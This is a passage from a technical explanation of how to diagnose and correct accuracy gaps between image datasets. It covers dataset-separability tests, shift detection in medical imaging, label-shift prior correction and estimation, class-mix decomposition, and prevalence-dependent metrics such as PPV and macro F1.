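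Together, the experiments are strong evidence that these networks use resolution as a cue, but they don't show that it is the only important one. Saleknia and Sabokrou object that the earlier corruptions left traces of resolution, but one of those corruptions shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels. That should remove most of the softness that marks an enlarged image, though shrinking may leave traces of its own. The network in that earlier test still scored 78.4%, better than Saleknia and Sabokrou's network did after a much milder reduction. It had trained on a hundred times as many images, so it may have learned more about content.

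They offer another explanation for why accuracy rises with more training images, which is that the network estimates each collection's range of sizes more accurately. But they also show that 2,000 images are enough to reproduce the range of sizes in CC almost perfectly, while Liu and He found that accuracy kept rising from 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection to 84.7% with a million. The explanation may still be partly right, because a network may need many examples to learn what the traces look like, but a better estimate of the sizes can't account for all of the increase.

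### Clustering without dataset labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and argue that the collections hardly differ in content at all. They used DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3 trained on 142 million unlabeled images. DINOv2 turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, which tend to be similar for images with similar subjects. Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images into three clusters by their features, ignoring which collection each image came from. They then matched each cluster to a collection, choosing the matching that put the most images in their own collection's cluster. This placed 47% of the images correctly, against 33% by chance. Larger versions of DINOv2 did no better at separating the collections, although they improved the clustering of CIFAR-10, a set of images of ten kinds of object, from 82% to 96%.

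However, when they trained a linear probe, which leaves the features unchanged, it predicted the right collection for 67% of images. The features therefore already contained information that distinguishes the collections, even though the clustering had not separated them.

They reply that the probe picks up resolution. To test this, they enlarged DataComp images with a super-resolution model, which sharpens an image without changing its subject. The probe told the enlarged versions from the originals with 76.6% accuracy, while clustering stayed at 50%, which is chance. The point is fair, so the 67% is not a clean measure of content, but neither is the 47%.

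A clustering algorithm groups images by whatever varies most among them, which need not be what distinguishes the datasets. Suppose two bird datasets each contain half land birds and half water birds, but every bird in the source is in flight and every bird in the target is on the ground. With two clusters, the algorithm might well put the land birds in one and the water birds in the other. Each cluster would then be half source and half target, and the agreement would be 50%, even though every source image differs from every target image in whether the bird is flying. Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried using more clusters, but this helps only if some of the clusters happen to reflect the difference between the datasets.

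This matters more for an accuracy gap than for web collections, because the source and target datasets contain the same classes by design, and class is usually the most obvious way to group the images. We should therefore expect weak clusters even if the datasets differ in background, pose or equipment.

Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves describe differences in content. Among correctly clustered images, 86% of those from YFCC showed scenery, streets or vehicles, and 84% of those from DataComp were products, graphics or text. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because they leave out the incorrectly clustered images, but the themes are much the same as those in the captions. The disagreement is about how much the content differs, and nobody has measured that separately from other differences between the datasets.

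### From separable datasets to an accuracy gap

A network trained to tell which dataset an image came from will use any cue that works. Saleknia and Sabokrou compare removing the cues one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole, because there may always be another, such as the shape of the image or a trace of the software that saved it.

A dataset classifier can tell two datasets apart using features that a bird classifier has no reason to learn. Resolution, for example, helps a bird classifier recognise birds only if it is correlated with species in the source dataset. If every source image is 640 pixels wide and every target image is 100, a dataset classifier will be nearly perfect, but the bird classifier had no reason to learn anything from the width. It may still do worse on the target because small pictures show less detail, or it may do just as well. High separability shows that the datasets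 differ, but not whether the task classifier uses the difference or is less accurate because of it.

There is a mathematical link between the two, but it is loose. Let α be the accuracy of the best possible dataset classifier on equal numbers of images from two datasets. Then

accuracy gap ≤ 2α − 1

provided that the same image would get the same correct label in both datasets. The reason is that 2α − 1 equals the largest difference between the datasets in the share of images that have any given property. "The task classifier labels it correctly" is one such property, so its share can't differ by more than that.

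If α is 85%, the accuracy gap could be anywhere from zero to 70 points. If α is 52%, the gap could be at most 4 points. But a real dataset classifier may be much less accurate than the best possible one, so a score of 52% suggests that the datasets are similar but doesn't prove it.

Comparing several dataset classifiers gives more information than a single score. One might receive only the width and height of each image, another only a caption, and a third the image after resizing everything to a common small size. If width and height are enough to name the dataset, the audit has found a difference in resolution, and the next step is to change the resolution of the test images and see whether the task classifier's answers change. (The output of a dataset classifier can also serve to weight source images so that they resemble the target.)

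### Sorting a shift without target labels

A dataset classifier takes time to train, and a hospital checking its scans every week would need a new one each time. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore built a procedure from faster statistical tests. It classifies a shift as prevalence shift (their name for label shift), covariate shift or a mixture of both, and it needs no labels from the target dataset. Covariate shift here includes changes in the scanner and in who the patients are.

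The procedure compares a reference set, which consists of held-out source images, with a sample of target images.

1. **Compare the outputs.** Run the task classifier on both sets. For each class, compare the predicted probabilities in the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves.
2. **Compare the features.** Run an encoder on both sets, that is, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Compress each list to 32 numbers and compute the *maximum mean discrepancy*, explained below.
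3. **Decide whether there is a shift.** A classifier with C classes gives C tests on outputs and one on features. To keep the overall rate of false alarms near 5%, each test has to pass a threshold of 5% divided by C + 1, or 1.7% for two classes. If no test passes, stop.
4. **Estimate the class mix of the target** from the task classifier's outputs, using one of the methods for label shift.
5. **Resample the reference set** so that its class mix matches the estimate.
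6. **Repeat the comparisons** with the resampled reference set.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a measure of similarity between two images, which is 1 if their features are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the target set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. Shuffling the images between the two sets many times shows how often chance alone produces a value as large as the one observed. Related images have to stay together in the shuffle. For mammograms, Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole examinations of four images, for the same reason that a confidence interval for camera traps should be computed by resampling whole cameras.

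The verdict depends on the repeated comparisons in step 6:

- If the features no longer differ, the procedure reports prevalence shift.
- If the features still differ, but a difference in outputs has disappeared, it reports a mixed shift.
- If the features still differ, and the outputs either still differ or never did, it reports covariate shift only.

### Detection rates

Both kinds of test are necessary because they detect different types of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues resampled four medical datasets to create shifts of known type, for example by raising the share of scans from one scanner. They then counted how often each test detected the shift over 200 repetitions.

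The output test was better at detecting changes in prevalence. With 1,000 target images, the feature tests detected fewer than half of these changes on average. If more patients are ill, the classifier predicts illness more often, but the overall look of the images may barely change.

The result was the reverse for covariate shifts. The output test caught fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. A pneumonia classifier can give the same range of answers for men and women, so its outputs may barely change when the share of women does. On mammograms from 250 examinations, the output test caught 25% of the scanner changes, while feature tests caught at least 80% unless the encoder had random weights.

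Encoders trained without labels did best. With 250 images they detected 85% of the changes in the share of women, and with 1,000 images they detected all of them. The task classifier's own encoder did worse, presumably because it had learned to discard information irrelevant to the diagnosis. An encoder trained without labels on ordinary photographs from ImageNet worked well on medical images, so a suitable encoder is easy to obtain.

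With 1,000 images, using both kinds of test together detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed near 5%, except on the mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

Naming the type of shift is harder than noticing it.

| Shift | Data | Target images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | average over all datasets | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | average over all datasets | 1,000 | 95% |
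| Scanner or site | average over three datasets | 500 (mammograms: 1,000) | 89% |
| Share of women and prevalence | RSNA chest X-rays | 1,000 | 97% |
| Share of women and prevalence | PadChest chest X-rays | 1,000 | 75% |
| Scanner or site and prevalence | retinal photographs | 1,000 | 100% |
| Scanner or site and prevalence | PadChest chest X-rays | 1,000 | 77% |
| Scanner or site and prevalence | EMBED mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |

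The rows for mixed shifts are the most relevant, because two datasets from different places will usually differ in both respects. The procedure got these shifts right 85% of the time overall, but it was wrong about one time in four on PadChest.

These tests were also fairly easy. Most of the artificial shifts changed the proportions of scanners or patients already in the dataset, whereas a new hospital may use a scanner that produced none of the reference images. That shift would be easier to detect, but it could also distort the task classifier's outputs more, and the prevalence estimate depends on those outputs.

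### How the estimate of prevalence can go wrong

The hazy birds illustrate the problem. In that example the class mix was 80% land birds in both datasets, but haze reduced recall from 95% to 80% for land birds and from 70% to 55% for water birds. The classifier therefore answers "land bird" for this share of images:

- Source: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 30% = 82%
- Target: 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 45% = 73%

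A method for label shift assumes that recall hasn't changed. It looks for the share of land birds, π, that would produce 73% with the old recalls:

π × 95% + (1 − π) × 30% = 73%, which gives π = 66%

The true share of land birds is still 80%. If the procedure then resamples the reference set to 66% land birds, the classifier will predict "land bird" equally often in both sets, and the difference in outputs may disappear. The features still differ because of the haze, so the procedure would report a mixed shift, although only the haze has changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the full range of probabilities rather than just the final predictions, so it may still detect a difference in outputs, but this isn't guaranteed.

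The procedure can also make the opposite error and miss a change in class mix. If a new scanner has altered the outputs too, they may still differ after resampling, and the procedure then reports only covariate shift.

The procedure has to assume label shift in step 4 to find out in step 6 whether label shift is the right description. Better tests can't fully solve this problem. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out that without some assumption about the kind of shift, one can't meaningfully predict the labels in the target dataset or even how often each occurs.

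A finding of covariate shift also doesn't identify what changed in the images. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't distinguish a new scanner from a new population, and suggest adding records such as patients' ages. For the bird images, the procedure would report covariate shift for both haze and unusual backgrounds, although they need different remedies.

### Two slips in the definitions

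The paper's formulas don't quite match its method, which matters to anyone implementing the procedure. The paper defines label shift as a change in p(y) with p(y | x) fixed, and covariate shift as a change in p(x) with p(y | x) fixed. But p(y) is the average of p(y | x) over all the images, so if p(y | x) is fixed, p(y) can change only if p(x) does. Under these definitions, every label shift is also a covariate shift, and the procedure would have no separate types of shift to sort.

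The method relies on the usual definition of label shift, in which p(x | y) stays fixed. Resampling the reference set changes the proportion of each class but not the distribution of images within it, so it reproduces the target only if that distribution is the same in both datasets. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states the same assumption and defines the class ratio as a class's share of the target data divided by its share of the source data.

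The other slip is that Roschewitz and colleagues use this ratio inconsistently. Equation 2 defines it as the reference share divided by the target share, but equation 4 multiplies the reference share by it to get the target share, which works only if the ratio is the target share divided by the reference share. Suppose that 10% of reference patients and 30% of target patients have pneumonia. The ratio from equation 2 is 1/3, so equation 4 gives a target prevalence of 3.3%. With the ratio inverted to 3, equation 4 gives the correct 30%. Equation 3, which estimates the ratio from the classifier's outputs, also fits target over reference, so the mistake is probably just in the written definition and needn't have affected the results.

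### When target labels are available

The procedure is meant for hospitals that don't yet have labels for their incoming scans. Anyone who has measured an accuracy gap already has labels for the target set, because computing accuracy requires them, and so can count the classes instead of estimating the class mix. They can then resample the reference set to match and compare features and outputs again. In the hazy example, the count would give 80% land birds rather than the estimated 66%, which would avoid the false finding of a mixed shift.

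Comparing one class at a time is better still. If land birds have different features in the source and the target, something about the images within that class has changed, regardless of the class mix. A class with few images may show no significant difference only because the test lacks power. With many thousands of images, the test will detect differences too small to matter for accuracy.

Looking at the images can help show how two datasets differ. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which dataset a cropped image of a car came from, then examined the crops it classified most confidently. They found that one dataset showed cars mostly from the side, while in another, small objects often hid part of the car. Once researchers can describe such a difference, they can measure it, or remove it from the test images to see whether accuracy recovers.

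## Removing the effect of different class frequencies

A difference in class mix is the easiest cause of an accuracy gap to correct, but people use "class imbalance" for three separate problems. First, accuracy is an average over images, so a new mix changes it even if the classifier recognises each class as well as before. Reweighting the classes corrects the average. Second, the classifier has learned how common each class was in the source, and it favours the common classes when an image is unclear, although they may be rare in the target. Adjusting the classifier's probabilities corrects this preference. Third, the classifier has little to learn from when a class has few source images, and fixing that requires more or better training images.

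### Splitting the gap between class mix and recall

In the earlier bird example, the share of land birds fell from 80% to 20% and nothing else changed. Suppose the target photographs are also somewhat harder, so that recall falls from 95% to 90% for land birds and from 70% to 60% for water birds. Accuracy on the source is still 90%, but on the target it is now 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 60% = 66%.

We can split the 24-point gap by changing the class mix and the recalls one at a time. If we change the mix first and keep the source's recalls, accuracy is 75%, as in the earlier example, so the mix accounts for 15 points and the lower recalls for the remaining 9. We could equally change the recalls first and keep the source's mix. Accuracy would then be 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84%, which attributes 6 points to the recalls and 18 to the mix.

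The two answers differ by 3 points because the changes interact. The new mix replaces land birds with water birds in 60% of the images. That lowers accuracy by 0.6 × 25 = 15 points when the recalls are 25 points apart, as in the source, and by 0.6 × 30 = 18 points when they are 30 points apart, as in the target.

A common solution is to average the two orders, a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for comparing rates between populations:

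class-mix part = sum over classes of (source share − target share) × average of the two recalls

recall part = sum over classes of (source recall − target recall) × average of the two shares

For the birds, the class-mix part is 0.6 × 92.5 − 0.6 × 65 = 16.5 points, and the recall part is 5 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 7.5 points. The formula also shows how much each class contributes to the recall part, here 2.5 points from land birds and 5 from water birds. Splitting the 3 shared points equally is only a convention, so it's worth reporting the results of both orders as well. (The problem gets worse with more than two causes, as "Dividing the gap among its causes" explains.)

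If you only want to remove the effect of different class mixes, you can compute both accuracies with the same class weights and skip the decomposition. The remaining gap depends on which weights you choose: it is 6 points with the source's mix, 9 with the target's, and 7.5 with equal weights. Someone planning to use the classifier on the target population would want the target's mix. Comparing several target datasets requires one mix for all of them, and the source's is a natural choice.

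Reweighting works only if the target has enough images of each class. If a class makes up 10% of the source but has five images in the target, a single image changes its recall by 20 points and the reweighted accuracy by 2 points. If the target has no images of a class, its recall there is undefined. Fergus couldn't evaluate seven classes of the African camera-trap classifier, including gorilla, chimpanzee and giant pangolin, because they don't occur in the target datasets. A fair comparison would leave the same seven classes out of the source score.

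Another approach is to discard images until both test sets have the same class mix. Koh and colleagues did this for Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, by discarding patches, most of them normal, until half of those left in every split contained tumour. So a change in class mix can't be part of its 22.9-point accuracy gap.

### Balanced accuracy and macro F1

*Balanced accuracy* is the plain average of the per-class recalls, so every class counts equally however many images it has. Label shift doesn't change these recalls, so it doesn't change balanced accuracy.

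*Macro F1* also gives every class equal weight, which makes it look like a safe alternative. It averages the F1 score of each class, and F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the images given a label that really belong to that class. Precision does depend on the class mix. Take the original bird example, in which recall stays at 95% and 70% and only the mix changes from 80/20 to 20/80:

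| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Precision for land birds | 92.7% | 44.2% |
| Precision for water birds | 77.8% | 98.2% |
| Macro F1 | 83.8% | 71.0% |

The classifier mistakes 30% of water birds for land birds in both datasets. These mistakes make up 6% of the source images but 24% of the target images, more than the 19% that are correctly labelled land birds. Macro F1 falls by nearly 13 points, although the classifier's error rate for each class is the same in both datasets. Weighting the target images to match the source's class frequencies before counting correct and incorrect predictions removes this effect.

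The choice of metric can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) tested Fish, a training method meant to help classifiers work at new sites, on an early version of the iWildCam camera-trap data. Fish beat standard training by about 1% on accuracy but was about 1% worse on macro F1. The paper attributes this to Fish doing worse on the rarer species. Whether Fish is an improvement depends on how much the rare species matter to the user.

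### The source class mix in the classifier's decisions

Metrics describe the classifier's decisions, but the decisions themselves also depend on the source's class mix. A classifier usually gives each class a probability and picks the most probable one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a source image x shows class y is

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

where p(y) is the class's share of the source. Under label shift p(x | y) is the same in the target, but the share changes to q(y) and the overall frequency of the image to q(x):

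p′(y | x) = p(x | y) × q(y) / q(x)

Solving the first equation for p(x | y) and substituting it into the second gives

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) × q(y) / p(y) × p(x) / q(x)

The last factor is the same for every class, so it only rescales the probabilities. We can drop it and divide by the total at the end, so that the probabilities add up to one:

p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y) / p(y)

This is the *prior correction*. It needs no retraining because it only multiplies each class's output by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the bird classifier gives an unclear photograph a 70% probability of showing a land bird. On the target, the ratio is 1/4 for land birds and 4 for water birds, so the products are 0.175 and 1.2. Dividing by their sum gives a corrected land bird probability of 0.175 / 1.375, or 13%, and the decision changes to "water bird".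 With these class shares, the original probability of a land bird must be above 94% for the decision to remain "land bird".

The p(y) in the formula has to be the class frequencies that the classifier effectively trained on. Developers often oversample rare classes during training to even out the frequencies. In that case, p(y) is the evened-out frequencies, and using the source dataset's original ones would correct for a bias that the classifier doesn't have.

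The formula also needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose the classifier assigns a 99% probability of "land bird" to a group of photographs of which only 80% show land birds. The correct odds are 4 to 1, and the correction divides them by 16, which gives a 20% probability of a land bird. But the classifier's odds are 99 to 1, so the corrected probability is 86%. The classifier would then label such photographs "land bird" even though, at the new class frequencies, most of them show water birds. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated and mentions bias-corrected temperature scaling as one remedy. This method uses labelled held-out images to fit one number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, plus an adjustment for each class.

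An early experiment shows that a classifier can have the wrong prior without any accuracy gap. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes. They tested it on sets in which one class made up from 10% to 90% of the cases, and averaged the results over ten runs.

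| Share of class 1 in the test set | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with the true shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 92.0% |

The uncorrected accuracy varies little, presumably because the network recognised both classes about equally well, so comparing source and target accuracy would not reveal a problem. Yet at 10% the network would have been 3.9 points more accurate if it had favoured the much more common class in doubtful cases.

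Prior correction differs from reweighting a metric because it changes the classifier's decisions, and therefore the recalls. It usually raises recall for classes that are more common in the target and lowers it for the others. A report should therefore give the target accuracy both with and without the correction. The accuracy without it measures the classifier as trained, and the difference between the two measures how much knowing the target's class frequencies improves accuracy.

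### Estimating an unknown class mix

Prior correction requires the class frequencies in the target dataset. A hospital that wants to correct its classifier for next month's patients has no labels to count, so it has to estimate these frequencies from the classifier's outputs.

Lipton and colleagues use the *confusion matrix*, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. For the birds, held-out source images show that it answers "land bird" for 95% of land birds and 30% of water birds. If π is the unknown share of land birds in the target, it should answer "land bird" for this share of the target images:

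π × 95% + (1 − π) × 30%

Suppose it does so for 43% of them. Solving for π gives 20%. With more classes, there is one such equation for each possible answer, and inverting the matrix solves them together.

The method uses only the classifier's final answers, so it doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it does need an invertible matrix. If the classifier gave the same mix of answers for coots and moorhens, we couldn't work out the share of each from its answers. Classes that are hard to tell apart make the estimates unstable. In the bird example, an error of 1 point in the share of "land bird" answers causes an error of 1.5 points in π, but if the two rates were 60% and 50% instead of 95% and 30%, it would cause an error of 10 points.

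Saerens and colleagues offered a different solution, based on *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a general method for estimating hidden quantities in repeated steps:

1. Start by assuming that the target has the source's class shares.
2. Apply the prior correction to every target image, using the current shares.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the target images. The averages are the new shares.
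4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

Each round either raises the probability of the target images under the estimated shares or leaves it unchanged. For example, suppose the bird classifier outputs only two different probabilities, one for each answer. The estimated share of land birds starts at the source's 80%, falls to 53%, 38%, 31%, 27% and 25% over five rounds, and eventually reaches the correct 20%. A real classifier gives a different probability for each image, which is more informative. In Saerens and colleagues' experiment with artificial data, five rounds were always enough.

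EM was more accurate than the confusion matrix in that experiment when the shares were far from equal. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix 18.1%. When it was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. But the comparison was probably unfair to the confusion matrix, because Saerens and colleagues computed it on the training data, where a classifier makes fewer mistakes than on new data. If a classifier is right 97% of the time on its training data and 88% of the time on new data, this difference alone turns a true share of 10% into an estimate of 18%. The later methods of this type that Popordanoska and colleagues describe use held-out data.

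Even these rough estimates recovered most of the lost accuracy. At a true share of 10%, correcting with the EM estimate gave 93.6% accuracy and the confusion-matrix estimate gave 93.1%, compared with 94.0% for the true share. Saerens and colleagues also tested whether the shares had changed, by comparing the probability of the new data under the old shares with its probability under the estimated ones. The test detected the change in all ten runs for every share except 50%. At 50%, the shares had not changed, and the test raised no false alarms.

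All this assumes that the images within each class look the same in both datasets. A change in appearance distorts the estimate, as it did with the hazy birds. In the example at the start of this section, where recall also fell, the share of land birds estimated from the confusion matrix is 31%, but the true share is 20%. EM gives the same estimate here, since there are only two different output probabilities. Combining this estimate with the old recalls gives a predicted accuracy of 78% on the target, when the actual accuracy is 66%.

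With a larger change in appearance, the two methods fail differently. If the classifier labeled only 25% of the target images "land bird", the confusion matrix would give a share of −8%. A negative share is impossible, so it is a sign that the assumption may be wrong, though sampling error can also produce one. EM can't return a negative share, so it would return 0%, which looks like a legitimate result. The significance test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it assumes that only the shares can have changed.

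### Classes that the classifier learned poorly

The bird classifier recognises only 70% of water birds in the source. This could be because it favours the more common land birds, because it saw too few water birds to learn what they look like, or because water birds are harder to recognise. Switching to balanced accuracy raises the weight of water-bird recall in the source score from 20% to 50%, but whatever the cause, the classifier still gets the same photographs wrong.

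Learning a class poorly lowers its recall on both datasets, so it doesn't always cause a gap. It contributes to the gap if the target contains more of that class, and this effect is counted in the class-mix part of the decomposition. It also contributes if what the classifier learned about the class fails more easily when the pictures change. That could be why recall fell by 10 points for water birds but only 5 for land birds.

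A retraining control can test whether class frequencies in the training data affect the accuracy gap other than by making the classifier favor the common class. Suppose the source has 800 training photographs of land birds and 200 of water birds. An experimenter can train one classifier on 200 of each, and another on 320 land birds and 80 water birds, so that both use 400 photographs. The experimenter then adjusts both classifiers' probabilities to equal class shares, so that a preference for the common class doesn't affect the comparison, and tests both on the source and the target with the same class weights.

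If the gap is smaller for the classifier trained on balanced data, the imbalance in the source contributed to it. If recall for water birds rises equally on both datasets, the imbalance was lowering accuracy without widening the gap in recall. If neither happens, the gap has another cause. Each classifier needs several training runs because small training sets give variable results. The balanced classifier is also trained on fewer land birds, so its recall for them may fall.

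Giving rare classes more weight in training is easier, but it's a weaker test because it adds no new images. Koh and colleagues tried it on iWildCam, weighting the training images so that every label counted equally. The 129,809 training images cover up to 182 classes, an average of about 713 per class, so each image of a species with only seven would need a weight of about 100. The classifier would still train on only those seven images of the species, perhaps all of one animal, and might just memorise them.

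Weighting lowered macro F1 from 47.0 to 42.2 on the cameras used for training and from 31.0 to 26.2 on new cameras, so the gap stayed at 16.0 points. The exact match is partly luck, since there were three runs with weighting and three without. This is some evidence that label weights alone won't close the gap, but it doesn't show what more photographs of the rare species would do.

### Many rare classes: iWildCam

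iWildCam has 182 classes, one of which is "empty", for photographs with no animal in them. Empty photographs make up about a third of the dataset, ocellated turkeys 8% and great curassows 6%, while many species have only a handful of images. The mix also differs from camera to camera, because each one photographs whatever lives nearby.

Koh and colleagues report results for four sets of held-out images, two from the training cameras on other days and two from new cameras:

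| Test images | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras, validation set | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| Training cameras, test set | 75.7 | 47.0 |
| New cameras, validation set | 62.7 | 37.4 |
| New cameras, test set | 71.6 | 31.0 |

The usual comparison between the two test sets gives an accuracy gap of 4.1 points. But accuracy differs by 6.8 points between the two sets from the training cameras, and by 8.9 points between the two sets from new cameras, even though the new cameras were divided between those sets at random. Of the two sets from new cameras, the one with higher accuracy has lower macro F1.

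Koh and colleagues attribute part of the difference in accuracy to the smaller share of empty photographs in the new-camera validation set. If a classifier is right on 90% of empty photographs and 65% of the others, reducing the share of empty photographs by 10 percentage points lowers its accuracy by 2.5 points. Koh and colleagues attribute part of the difference in macro F1 to the sets containing different species, because macro F1 averages only over the classes that occur in a set. A rare species that the classifier never gets right lowers the score of any set that contains it, so two macro F1 scores are comparable only if they average over the same classes.

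Macro F1 is noisy even when the classes are the same. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that many iWildCam classes have ten or fewer test images, so their F1 scores are very imprecise. A class with ten images has almost no effect on accuracy in a test set of 42,791, but it counts as much toward macro F1 as the class containing all the empty photographs.

The bootstrap doesn't work well here because resampling the test images often leaves out a rare class entirely. This biases the macro F1 estimate, so Miller and colleagues avoided the bootstrap. Resampling whole cameras, which is otherwise the better method, has the same problem. The test set has 48 cameras, so a species that only one of them photographed is missing from 36% of the resampled sets.

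They used a rough formula instead. For each class, they took the margin of error for a proportion of 50% measured on as many images as the class has, which is about ±31 points for ten images. They then averaged these margins over the classes and divided by the square root of the number of classes. With 100 classes of ten images each, the margin for macro F1 would be about ±3 points. The formula treats the images as independent, but ten photographs of a rare species may come from a single visit by one animal, in which case the true uncertainty could be much larger.

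A 16-point gap in macro F1 is probably too large to be noise alone, but differences of a few points between classifiers may well be noise. It helps to set a minimum number of images per class in both datasets before testing, average only over the classes that meet it, and state how many classes were left out. The decomposition into class mix and recall is less sensitive to rare classes, because it weights each class by its share of the images.

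### Medical metrics that depend on prevalence

Medical studies often report metrics other than accuracy, and many of these change with prevalence. *Sensitivity* is recall for patients with the disease, and *specificity* is recall for patients without it. Neither changes under label shift. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the medical name for precision, the share of positive results that are correct:

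PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The following figures are for a hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% at every prevalence. The last row is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well predictions and labels agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Metric | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
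|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| PPV | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| F1 for the disease | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, also stays the same under label shift, but AUPRC, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, changes.

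The effect was large in the RARE25 challenge, a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that raises the risk of cancer of the gullet. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*) tested systems from 11 teams on 23,176 images without cancerous changes and 3,232 images with them, a prevalence of 12%. They also resampled the positive images to get one for every 100 normal images, which is closer to what doctors see in routine check-ups. With the threshold set to detect 90% of the positive images, the best system's positive predictive value (PPV) was 32% on the full test set and 3.5% at the lower prevalence.

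Prevalence explains almost all of that fall. A PPV of 32% on the full set means the system flagged about 27% of the normal images. If it flags the same 27% when there are 100 normal images for every positive one, the formula gives a PPV of 3.3%. The system tells the images apart equally well in both cases, but at the lower prevalence there are nearly 30 false alarms for every true positive. The ranking of the teams also depended on the metric and the prevalence. The system with the best AUPRC on the full set lost first place on that metric after resampling.

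Metrics that don't depend on class frequencies can help diagnose an accuracy gap. One team's AUROC averaged 0.946 in cross-validation on the training data but was 0.771 on the challenge's development set. Label shift can't explain the drop, because it leaves AUROC unchanged. The images within each class probably differed between the datasets. The team attributed the drop to differences between centres and imaging conditions, though AUROC is also uncertain when a dataset has few positive images.

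Metrics that depend on prevalence are more informative for deciding whether to use a system. Jaspers and colleagues warn that balanced accuracy can make a system look more useful than it is, because even a modest false-positive rate produces many false alarms when the disease is rare. They recommend reporting PPV at the recall the clinic requires. Researchers can still calculate this PPV from a study with a different prevalence by putting the study's sensitivity and specificity, along with the clinic's prevalence, into the PPV formula.

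According to Jaspers and colleagues, prevalence matters when recalibrating the probabilities, choosing the rule that turns them into a decision, and assessing performance. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) propose a workflow for handling prevalence shifts in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*. A forerunner of that paper, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), notes that research has paid little attention to the problem compared with new training methods and network designs.

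Some metrics can't be used to tell whether a developer has dealt with the first two stages. With two classes, prior correction multiplies the odds of every image by the same number, so it doesn't change how the images rank. AUROC and PPV at a fixed recall are therefore the same with and without it. Accuracy at the threshold in use reveals a missing correction.

Sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence only if the mix of patients stays the same within each group, those with the disease and those without it. In RARE25, every team's system reliably detected advanced lesions, while most systems missed the subtlest ones. A hospital that sees patients at a later stage of the disease would therefore measure a higher sensitivity with the same system, even at the same prevalence. Reweighting by disease status can't remove that difference, but reweighting by stage could, if both datasets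 record stage.

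## Removing the effect of contrast and other pixel statistics

Once both test sets have the same class weights, most of the remaining accuracy gap comes from how the images within each class look. Pixel statistics, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, are the easiest of these differences to study because software can change them without changing the subject. If the target images are duller than the source images, you can dull the source images to match and see whether accuracy falls. You can also make the target images more vivid and see whether accuracy recovers.

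### Measures of brightness, contrast and detail

Let I₁ to I_N be the brightness values of an image's N pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The mean brightness μ and the root-mean-square (RMS) contrast σ are

μ = (1/N) × sum of I_i

σ = √[(1/N) × sum of (I_i − μ)²]

RMS contrast is the standard deviation of the brightness values. A uniformly grey image has a contrast of 0, and an image that is half black and half white has the maximum, 0.5.

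To give an image a new brightness μ′ and contrast σ′, replace each pixel value I with

I′ = μ′ + (σ′/σ) × (I − μ)

For example, a hazy four-pixel image with values 0.36, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.64 has a mean brightness of 0.50 and a contrast of 0.10. To give it a brightness of 0.40 and a contrast of 0.20, the formula doubles each pixel's distance from the mean and then subtracts 0.10 from every pixel. The new values are 0.12, 0.36, 0.44 and 0.68. The doubling also applies to any random noise from the camera. With a contrast of 0.40 instead, the darkest pixel would be −0.16. Software would have to set it to 0, and detail in the darkest areas would disappear.

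Several other statistics are worth measuring:

- Channel means are the average red, green and blue values. They change with the lighting, the camera's colour settings or, in pathology, the dye.
- The histogram counts the pixels at each brightness. Two images can have the same mean and contrast but different histograms.
- The frequency spectrum describes how much of the variation is in broad shapes and how much is in fine detail. Blur weakens the fine detail, and noise adds to it.
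- Native resolution is the image's width and height before any resizing.
- Compression settings include the JPEG quality and chroma subsampling, which stores colour more coarsely than brightness.

It's best to compare the full distribution of each statistic within each class, because two datasets can have the same average contrast even if one mixes very low-contrast and very high-contrast pictures.

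### Matching the images in both directions

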